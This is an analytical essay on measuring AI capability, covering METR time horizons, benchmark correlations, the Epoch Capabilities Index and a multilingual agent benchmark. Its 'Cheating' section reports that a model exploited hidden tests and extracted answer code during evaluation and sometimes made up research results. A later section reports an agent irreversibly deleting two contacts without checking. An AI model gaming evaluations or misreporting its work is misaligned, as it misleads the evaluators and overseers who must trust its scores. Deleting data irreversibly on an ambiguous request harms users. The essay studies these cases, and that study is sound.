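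The human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to include many whose times are too high. One correction for this would cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though Barry could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone who gives up after five hours would have needed more than five hours to finish.

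Nguyen and Fithian found a further problem with human time as the unit. They used statistical models to estimate how hard each task is for AI from the results of all 26 AI models in the data, then compared that difficulty with the human time. Longer tasks were harder over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

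The same analysis supports using the chart to rank models. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's data thus rank models consistently over several years, even if "12 hours" is a poor description of the latest one. For a marker of frontier AI, the ranking matters more than the hours, though the data still cannot rank two models that both complete most of the long tasks.

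### Cheating

An agent that works on a computer for hours has many chances to raise its score without doing the task. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. Its reviewers use language models, keyword searches and their own reading to find suspicious runs, and they normally count those that involve cheating as failures.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that this rule largely determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

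| How METR treats runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the model's cheating as failure makes the horizon too short if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it never did. Leaving the runs out removed all the data on several long tasks, the ones that mattered most for the estimate.

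METR does not treat any of the three figures as a reliable measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Under METR's usual rule, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes, though it scored well above Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI also acknowledges in its safety document that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and made up research results, according to R&D World. OpenAI's legal and communications staff reviewed METR's report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

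METR adds that the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. Two testers could therefore get different horizons for the same model on the same tasks because one wrote clearer rules. The problem is probably worse with stronger models, since finding a hidden answer key takes programming skill. Horizons may therefore be hardest to measure for frontier models.

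### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model of METR's data. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then shrinks as a radioactive sample does, and the 50% horizon is a half-life:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The table compares this model with the logistic curve from the earlier example, in which the horizon is two hours.

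| Human time | Logistic curve (β = 1) | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

The two curves give similar success rates on short tasks but very different ones on long tasks. An agent with a two-hour horizon has almost no chance of completing two days' work if failures come at a constant rate, but it will sometimes succeed if the logistic curve is right.

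Comparing an AI model's 50% and 80% horizons is one way to test the constant-rate model. At a constant rate, the 80% horizon should always be 32% of the 50% horizon, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. For Opus 4.6 that is about 3.9 hours, but METR's fit gives little more than one hour. Part of the mismatch comes from agents sometimes failing very easy tasks. In Barry's altered record, where the AI model completed all of those tasks, the 80% horizon rose to just over two hours, against a predicted 2.9. The constant-rate model therefore fits better without stray failures on easy tasks, but it still overestimates success on short tasks.

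Barry also tried a Weibull survival curve, which generalizes the constant rate by letting the risk of failure per hour rise or fall during a task. He judged each method by how well it predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's logistic curve, and a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best. Success rates at different task lengths are therefore too noisy to settle the question.

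Repeated runs are more informative. If fatal mistakes happened at random and at the same rate on every task, six runs on a task at the model's horizon would be like six coin tosses, and all six would have the same result about once in 32 tries. In METR's analysis of GPT-5, all the runs had the same result on about two-thirds of the tasks near the model's horizon. Across all the models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of runs, every run had the same result. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and the fitted curve were right.

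A weaker form of Ord's idea, which lets the failure rate differ between tasks but keeps it constant within each one, comes much closer to METR's curve. If the rates are exponentially distributed across tasks with an average of one failure per h hours, the average chance of success on tasks of length t is exactly 1/(1 + t/h). This is the logistic curve with β = 1, so an agent could fail at a constant rate on every task and still produce METR's curve. But this version also predicts too much variation between runs. On tasks at the horizon, six runs of the same task would all succeed or all fail only two times in seven.

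The evidence fits better with the view that agents fail because of particular steps, rather than because a task takes a long time. Some tasks contain a step that the agent can't do, and it fails there on every run. If failures were random, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task would succeed at least once in five tries 97% of the time. But GPT-5 failed every run on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so more tries would have helped little with those tasks.

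### Realistic tasks and reliable success

The best-known objection to METR's chart is that its tasks are unlike real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin even says it is hard to state what of substance the chart shows. The essay quotes differences between the tasks and real work that METR itself had listed. A program scores every task, which rules out most open-ended work and questions of judgement. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few of the tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently, and a single mistake has severe consequences in few of them. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

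METR accepts most of this. It gives people and agents the same self-contained instructions to make the comparison fair, but professionals usually know far more about their own projects than instructions can include. METR therefore says its times are probably too long for an expert at work, and compares a two-hour task with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Its researchers also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), said many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support.

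METR and its critics thus agree on many of the facts. METR's follow-up found similar exponential growth in other fields, though with very different horizons at any one time. METR's method works less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which the time humans needed for tasks about videos poorly predicted whether an AI could complete them, and a 2026 study that found the same for a wide range of paid work. But on METR's software tasks, human time predicts difficulty well overall, which partly answers Marcus's objection that it is a strange measure of difficulty.

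Because the tasks are tidy, a horizon is a poor estimate of how much work an employer could hand over to a model. This distorts the ranking of models less, since they all face the same tasks. The ranking would be distorted if some laboratories trained their models much more heavily than others on problems that a program can check, because those models' horizons would rise faster than their usefulness. Whether horizons predict results on real work is disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that horizons greatly overstate those results.

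Marcus makes a different complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50% success rate is a low bar few employers would accept. The essay appeared in May 2026, when commentators said that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart. Marcus replied that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required a success rate of 80% or 95%. METR answers that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 1 has a 99% horizon of only 73 seconds. At that length, a single faulty task or careless slip by the agent would change the result.

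The 80% figures are uncertain. Moss argues that they are roughly ten times too high, because METR's method describes a task of typical difficulty for its length and ignores how much difficulty varies. Barry's checks mostly raised the 80% horizons, by up to 100%. Nguyen and Fithian also allowed difficulty to vary between tasks of the same length, and for the strongest models their curves nearly matched a version of METR's. A tenfold error therefore looks unlikely, at least for those models, but a twofold error in either direction would not be surprising.

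### Programming benchmarks and their replacements

Older programming benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved. The best known, SWE-bench, uses bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code from before the bug was fixed, edits it, and succeeds if the project's tests then pass. OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with deep research on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such problems that people had checked. The 30-point gap was clear evidence that one was a better programmer.

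Gaps between leading models can now be smaller than the effect of the scaffold. On one benchmark that R&D World cites, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 88.0. Sol's score rose to 91.9 when it ran in a mode that divides the work among several subagents, a gain about four times as large as the gap between the two models. Near the top of the scale, it is hard to tell from a benchmark like this which model is the stronger programmer.

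Newer or renewed tests, such as Terminal-Bench Science and the version of ExploitBench with recent software flaws, still leave room for better models to score higher. Renewing a test makes it able to distinguish between models again and reduces the risk of leaked answers, but its makers must keep finding new problems, and scores from different editions are not directly comparable.

METR has proposed a measure without a fixed top score, the "expenditure horizon", which compares what people and AI agents achieve for the same money. The first trial, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model that each further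 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

Each of six AI models then had up to $10,000 to spend on improving a record from March 2026. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same gain. An agent that quickly found a 1% improvement and then made no more progress would have a horizon of about $2,500, because a person would need about that much to match it. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

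This measure gives partial credit, so two models that would both fail a pass-or-fail test can get different scores. It also includes the cost of computing, which METR's time horizon leaves out. But the $2,500 estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and METR has tried the method on only one project, which volunteers had already improved many times. The speedrun's organiser thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original.

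METR's November 2026 update to its time horizon, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that take people far longer than those in the old set, and others that are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

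These additions answer part of Witkin's objection, since people now judge some of the work, but they make testing slower and more dependent on who judges. If every model's test designs are useless, that task cannot separate the leading models from the rest any better than a saturated benchmark. It will become a marker only when some models begin to succeed, as happened with ARC-AGI-3.

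## Are fluency, reasoning and long-task ability separate?

Premise 4 is that scores on reasoning and long tasks measure something distinct from fluency. Researchers usually check such claims by giving many models the same tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If models that do well in mathematics also do well in grammar, the two tests may measure the same ability, or something else may have raised both scores. Psychologists have faced this problem since 1904. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts how Charles Spearman observed that year that people's scores on different mental tests tended to go together, and proposed general intelligence as the cause.

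The same methods give different answers for language models. Some studies find that a single ability accounts for most of the differences between models, while one found three. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models and tests, and few of the tests measure fluency.

### Components and factors

Here are four invented models on three invented tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Grammar |
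|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 96 |
| B | 80 | 90 | 92 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 92 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 96 |

The Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of ranks, is 0.6 between mathematics and coding and exactly 0 between grammar and either of them.

Principal component analysis replaces the tests with a few weighted sums of them, called components. The software first rescales each test to have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, so the three tests have a total variance of 3. It then finds the weights that give the sum the largest variance, where the squared weights must add up to 1. In this example, those weights are 0.71 for mathematics, 0.71 for coding and 0 for grammar. The sum's variance is 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.6, or 53% of the total. Each later component must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Here the second is grammar alone, with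 33% of the variance, and the third is the difference between mathematics and coding, with 13%.

Rescaling can mislead when a test is close to saturated. The grammar scores differ by only 4 points and the mathematics scores by 30, but rescaling makes both tests count equally. If the 4 points were noise, the analysis would still give them their own component. A low correlation with a saturated test is therefore weak evidence of a separate ability.

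Factor analysis assumes that each score is caused by a few hidden abilities, called factors, plus an error specific to that test. It estimates how strongly each test depends on each factor, which is called the test's loading on that factor. Unlike components, factors can be correlated with each other. With either method, researchers have to look at which tests go together and choose a label such as "reasoning".

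### Three factors in 2023

The best-known evidence for separate abilities comes from *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, in which Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public set of test results. The models included several sizes of GPT-3 and of InstructGPT, a version OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension covered tasks such as summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage. Language modelling covered the grammar test BLiMP and next-token prediction on three collections of English text. Reasoning covered mathematics problems and pattern puzzles.

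The raw scores were already consistent with this. Across the 29 models, scores on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, correlated at 0.96, while scores on GSM8K and BLiMP correlated at 0.15. The next table gives the correlations between the factors, and between each factor and two properties of the models.

| | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 0.43 | | |
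| Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.22 | |
| Model size (logarithm) | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.23 | −0.50 | 0.44 |

The correlation of 0.22 between reasoning and language modelling has an uncertainty range of −0.14 to 0.53, so the data are consistent with both no relationship and a fairly strong one. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of following instructions and answering questions, was associated with better reasoning and worse language modelling.

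These results support premise 4, but the sample was small and the factor model fitted it poorly. The model scored 0.70 on a common measure of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.9. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, found nearly the same three factors. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two closely related language models, the largest versions of InstructGPT. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, and no other language model scored above 1.04.

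Two of the smallest InstructGPT models similarly affect the correlation between instruction tuning and language modelling. Their language modelling scores were −4.00 and −1.65, perhaps because the extra training damages models that small. Without them, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.3 instead of −0.5.

The language modelling factor may also be a poor measure of fluency. Three of its four main tests score how well a model predicts existing text, and instruction tuning deliberately moves a model away from that task. A tuned model may predict tweets less accurately but write clearer answers. The comprehension factor is closer to the understanding part of fluency, and its correlation with reasoning was 0.51. The study therefore separates reasoning from text prediction better than it separates reasoning from fluency.

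### One general factor

Other studies find that a single dimension accounts for most of the differences between models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the test scores of 77 models that had only been through pretraining. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the tests, including XWinograd, a multilingual test that asks which noun a pronoun refers to. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, so reasoning was still slightly distinct. A separate analysis of instruction-tuned models found similar results.

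The general component is somewhat weaker in newer tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3 in November 2025, analysed the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive, and those of the 12 benchmarks that mattered most ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the rest. Epoch AI filled in many missing scores using the five most similar models, which can make the tests look more alike than they are.

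The next component was barely larger than components in randomly generated data. It gave positive weights to agent tests, such as The Agent Company (simulated office work) and OSWorld (operating a computer), and negative weights to visual tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. Claude models held the top five places on it, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". The result suggests that agent skill can differ somewhat from mathematical skill, but it is too weak to show that the two are separate abilities.

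In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The gap would be wider if each category measured a very different ability. The four categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the comparison shows that coding and mathematics tests rank models similarly but provides little evidence about fluency.

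### How size and release date raise every correlation

Almost any two tests will look related across a set of models released over several years. Suppose each of the four invented models had a predecessor that scored 40 points lower in mathematics and coding and 8 points lower in grammar. Across all eight models, the correlation between mathematics and grammar rises from 0 to 0.78, and the first component grows from 53% of the variance to 88%. The correlation within each generation is still 0, so the increase comes entirely from the gap between old and new models.

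Real data have the same problem because newer models are usually trained with more computation, more data and better methods. Epoch AI points out that METR's results cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Those two models would rank in the same order on practically any test. The benchmark Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other tests.

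Krakauer looked for this effect by splitting models into periods. Across 19 models and five tests, the first component explained 90% of the variance. On four tests, it explained 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.90 to 0.43 over those periods. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models have begun to separate skill at hard problems from breadth of recall.

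Four models are too few to support that conclusion, as Krakauer acknowledges. They can yield at most three components, so the largest must explain at least a third of the variance, and with random scores it would often explain more than half. The drop to 64% is consistent with abilities separating, but it could also be due to which four models happened to have complete scores.

Size has a similar effect among models released close together. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 open models on six tests. They preferred a structure with one general factor and a smaller factor for each test. The general factor rose strongly and consistently with the number of parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis that uses results from the same public leaderboard, finds that the dominant factor in such data appears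 to be a proxy for size. A statistical model that treated size separately removed that factor and fitted the data better. The thesis also reports that its estimates predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately than an approach based on scaling laws did. A general factor of this kind reflects how much developers put into a model, which affects many abilities at once, so it is not evidence that those abilities are the same.

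Hardy and colleagues also found that post-training affected the smaller factors in different directions. Instruction tuning was associated with a large gain on the instruction-following factor (+1.82) and a loss on the factor for MuSR (−1.03), a test of reasoning about long stories. Model size made little difference to the instruction factor. But the researchers warn that flexible factor models fitted well even after they had randomly assigned the questions to tests, so a good fit does not confirm that a factor measures the ability it is named after.

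### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI assumes from the start that each model has one general capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. This approach comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different tests.

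Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a machine-learning test, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of ECI to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at separating models close to that difficulty and worse at separating the rest.

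The software estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the rise in ECI over time does not come from an assumption that newer models are better. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. Epoch AI uses a model's best result on each benchmark and corrects for guessing and for known errors in the tests. The corrections can be large, since about four in ten problems in the original FrontierMath had errors.

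According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. For a model with an ECI of 145.4, a 14-point gain would raise the expected score on WeirdML from 50% to 75%, and a 6-point gain would raise it to 62%. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the two rates also cover different periods.

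Whether the gain of 14 points represents more than twice as much improvement as a gain of 6 depends on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no one has a scale on which each point means the same improvement. The formula assumes that scores on all benchmarks follow S-shaped curves that differ only in position and steepness. A different type of curve could fit about as well and would stretch some gaps between models and shrink others. The order of the models depends much less on the choice of curve. The essay also notes that test makers write new benchmarks to separate the models that exist at the time, so an apparent acceleration can partly reflect a change in the tests.

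Nguyen and Fithian describe the same problem as a trade-off. METR ties its measure to hours of human work, which are easy to interpret, while Epoch AI gives up that link in the ECI so that it can combine many kinds of test. Epoch AI says that ECI values are informative only for comparing models.

### Fluency tests missing from the index

The tests behind the ECI matter more for premise 4 than its scale does. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks, up from 39 when it ran its component analysis. Most cover mathematics, coding, science, factual knowledge and agent tasks, and none tests translation, grammar or multilingual ability. METR's time horizons are also an input to the index, which is part of the reason the two will agree.

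*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI, describes writing as one of the five groups of tests in the ECI. But only one benchmark on the current list, Lech Mazur Writing, has writing in its name. Models must fit ten assigned elements into a short story, which a panel of language models marks from 0 to 10. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* labels the benchmark "flawed", and its data stop in August 2025. Fiction.liveBench tests comprehension of long texts, with 36 questions about 30 stories. Older tests such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande use everyday language but mainly test common sense.

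The formula also requires scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out ratings based on head-to-head contests between models, such as LMArena's. In the round-trip study, LMArena's ratings came closest to agreeing with translation quality.

The ECI includes almost no fluency tests. If scores on mathematics, coding and agent tests rise together, it will fit the data well whether or not fluency rises with them. The strong correlations that Epoch AI found between benchmarks therefore can't show whether fluency belongs to the general factor, so they aren't evidence for or against the part of premise 4 that concerns fluency.

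More capable models also tend to be more fluent in low-resource languages, based on a rough comparison of the ECI with the round-trip results for Swahili, Quechua and other such languages. Seven models appear in both sets of data. Their average pass rates on the two low-resource chains have a rank correlation of 0.61 with their ECI scores, and a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The main exception is Google's Gemma 4 31B, which ranks sixth of the seven on the ECI, with 142.4, but second in the low-resource languages. Without it, the correlation would be 0.94.

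### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI suggests two reasons why one dimension could explain so much. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

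Whether premise 4 is true depends on which world is closer to the real one. It would be false in a purely deep world and true in a purely contingent one, no matter how strongly the scores correlated.

The early success of language models is evidence for the deep explanation, since models that had only learned to predict ordinary web text overtook systems designed for particular language tasks. Ruan and colleagues report that they could accurately predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests, using data from weaker models. Yin and colleagues' experiment is also evidence for this explanation, because training a small model on ordinary chat prompts improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did.

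The contingent explanation fits other cases. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players but could only play Go. Epoch AI argues that Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and that this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Laboratories are also spending heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if one general ability determined performance on every task. Epoch AI treats this spending as suggestive, because laboratories might still do it if such training improved performance on many other tasks. A clearer example is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored close to the leading models on ARC-AGI-1 but far below them on ARC-AGI-3, perhaps because developers had years to train for the older test.

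A decisive test would be to score models on a new benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer had trained for, and see whether the scores follow the general component. Epoch AI sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for it. New benchmarks also get more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would make abilities look more independent than they are.

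Most of this evidence fits a mixture of the two worlds, in which pretraining improves many abilities together and later training improves some much more than others. If so, fluency and reasoning would rise together when developers train larger models on more text, and improve by different amounts when later training targets particular abilities. Premise 4 would then hold best for comparisons between models with similar pretraining, which are common near the frontier.

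### Models that are strong at one thing

Cases where one ability changes and another does not are better evidence than correlations, because a shared cause such as size cannot explain them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 on the ECI, up from 149.6 for GPT-5.1, released four weeks earlier, and the uncertainty ranges do not overlap. Yet Sam Altman conceded that the company had neglected GPT-5.2's writing. By his account, the writing suffered because OpenAI put its effort elsewhere, so the case is evidence that one ability can improve without the other, but it does not show that improving one must worsen the other.

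DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case because DeepSeek had only added reinforcement learning to one pretrained model. R1-Zero was strong at mathematics but weak at writing. Alibaba's Lumen is the reverse case, a small model that became strong at translation through specialised training.

Two models in Burnell and colleagues' scores show a similar contrast. GPT-NeoX had the best language modelling score of the 29 models, at 1.22, but a below-average reasoning score of −0.30. A version of Cohere's Command model scored below average on language modelling (−0.46) and above average on reasoning (0.50). If a single ability produced both scores, only noise should put a model ahead on one and behind on the other.

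Specialised models can also get a low general score even if they are very capable in their own field, as Epoch AI warns. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model, has an ECI of 95.6, while Yi-34B, a general model with the same release date in Epoch AI's data and almost the same number of parameters, has an ECI of 117.0. To show such differences, Epoch AI also calculates versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics version keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but estimates a model's capability from its mathematics scores alone. A model with a general ECI of 155 might have a mathematics score of 160, meaning that it does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

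The evidence for separating reasoning from long-task ability is weaker. Claude Fable 5.1 did far better than Fable 5 as an agent on Terminal-Bench Science but did not improve on FrontierMath. But Ruan and colleagues found that programming skill best explained how well models performed as agents, and METR's long tasks are mostly programming. A model that reasons poorly about code will fail many of those tasks at the first hard step, even if it uses tools well.

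Premise 4 requires reasoning and long-task ability to be separate from fluency, but not from each other. R1-Zero and Lumen are good evidence that training can separate reasoning from writing and translation. No comparable experiment has trained a model on long tasks and measured the effect on its prose. For long tasks, the premise therefore depends on the assumption that they draw on the same skills as programming and reasoning tests, which the correlations support but do not prove.

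## Reasoning and acting in languages other than English

Training can improve reasoning and fluency separately, but a model may still need fluency in a language to reason well in it. Giving a model the same task in several languages can test this. If its skill depends on fluency, its scores should be lowest in the languages it knows least, rather than the same in all of them.

### An agent test in eleven languages

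Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran this experiment on AI agents in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*. They started from Gaia2, an English benchmark in which an agent uses the apps on a simulated phone to carry out a user's requests. The phone holds one person's invented emails, calendar entries and contacts. Each task comes with the smallest set of actions that would complete it. A program compares the agent's actions with that set, and a language model judges any free text, such as an email or the final reply. There were 640 tasks, 160 for each of four abilities: carrying out instructions, searching, adapting to changes and handling ambiguous requests.

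Translating such a task takes more care than translating an exam question. If the user mentions a meeting by its title, the translated calendar must contain exactly that title, or the agent cannot find it. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B first translated the text on the phone. Another pass drew up a list of recurring names and terms, which the translator then had to follow when translating the user's requests and the expected answers. The ten languages were German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, all of which have more digital text than Quechua or Amharic.

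The grader's original instructions contained only English examples, so it might have rejected correct messages in other languages. The researchers rewrote the instructions and tested the new grader on 153 recorded runs that people had already marked as passes or failures, in English and in translation. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when two markers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The grader's kappa with the human markers was 0.97 in English and between 0.89 and 0.97 in the other languages.

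The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | English | Average of ten other languages | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 |
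| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 |

Every model did worse outside English, and the three closed models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) lost the least. The ranking of the seven models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.94, as a general capability factor would predict. The same two models would therefore have led on an English test.

Opus 4.7 also became less reliable outside English, where it could often still find the solution, but not every time. Its score fell by 9.1 points when one success in three tries was enough, 14.0 on a single try, and 17.5 when all three tries had to succeed.

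Six of the models ran in the same scaffold, but Kimi K2.6 needed a different one because the first dropped part of its output and left it with a score near zero. The choice of scaffold can change scores substantially. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 67 office tasks, many of which mix several languages, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in one scaffold and 69.8% in another. That difference is more than twice Opus 4.7's loss from the change of language.

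### How the agents fail

For three of the models, Caciolai and colleagues recorded the first check that each unsuccessful run failed. The next table shows how much each kind of failure rose outside English as a share of all runs, in percentage points.

| First check failed | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity, such as the number of emails found | +0.04 | −0.33 | +0.06 |
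| Category, such as who attends a meeting | +0.08 | +0.05 | −0.12 |
| Number of actions taken | +10.6 | +5.3 | +5.7 |
| Text of a message or reply | +6.2 | +3.4 | +3.5 |
| All failures | +17.0 | +9.3 | +11.1 |

Failures on quantities and categories barely changed. Wrong numbers of actions and poor replies accounted for nearly all of the rise in failures for Opus and GPT-5.4, and for about five-sixths of it for Kimi. The agents seem to have kept their ability to count and sort while getting worse at deciding what to do and what to tell the user. But the evidence that they still count as well is weaker than the tiny figures make it look, because a run that took the wrong number of actions could also contain a wrong total that nobody recorded.

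The count of actions is a strict test. An agent that leaves out a guest, then deletes the calendar entry and recreates it correctly, fails for taking too many actions even though the calendar ends up right. Outside English, all three agents also used a larger share of their actions to look things up and a smaller share to change anything. For Opus, the share of actions that changed something fell from 32.1% to 29.9%.

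One task shows how a small difference between languages can lead to a serious mistake. The user asks, "Delete my contact from the US", but the phone contains two American contacts. In English, "my contact" means one person, and in all three English runs Opus noticed the mismatch and asked the user before deleting anyone. It also asked in two of the three Spanish runs, and in the third it found only one of the two contacts. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian do not require a plural form, so the translated request could equally mean "my contacts". In those languages, Opus deleted both contacts in every run, and it could not undo the deletion.

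The researchers blame the translation for losing the clue that the user meant one person. That is debatable, because an assistant who found two matching people could have asked before deleting either, in any language. The model erred more clearly in a Spanish task to save 13 apartments, work out their average price and email the broker. In one run, Opus skipped the saving step, although it had mentioned it in its reasoning.

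### How much of the loss comes from the test

Caciolai and colleagues estimated that 55% of Opus's loss was due to the model, 35% to translation and 10% to the grader. They had another language model compare a sample of Opus's failed runs with successful English runs of the same tasks and assign each failure a cause. They then weighted the sample to match the mix of failures in the whole benchmark. Five linguists reviewed 140 of the labels and agreed with 128, though with only 15 of 22 in Japanese.

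Translation caused 59% of the failures on tasks that Opus never solved in the other language. In one case, a request for calendar events whose "titles" begin with a certain word became a request about job titles. On tasks that Opus solved in some runs but not others, the model itself caused 75% of the failures. The grader also made mistakes, once rejecting an email for misspelling a name as "Dupon" when Opus had correctly written "Dupont". If the model's 55% share of failures applies to Opus's single-try loss of 14.0 points, the model itself caused about 8 of those points.

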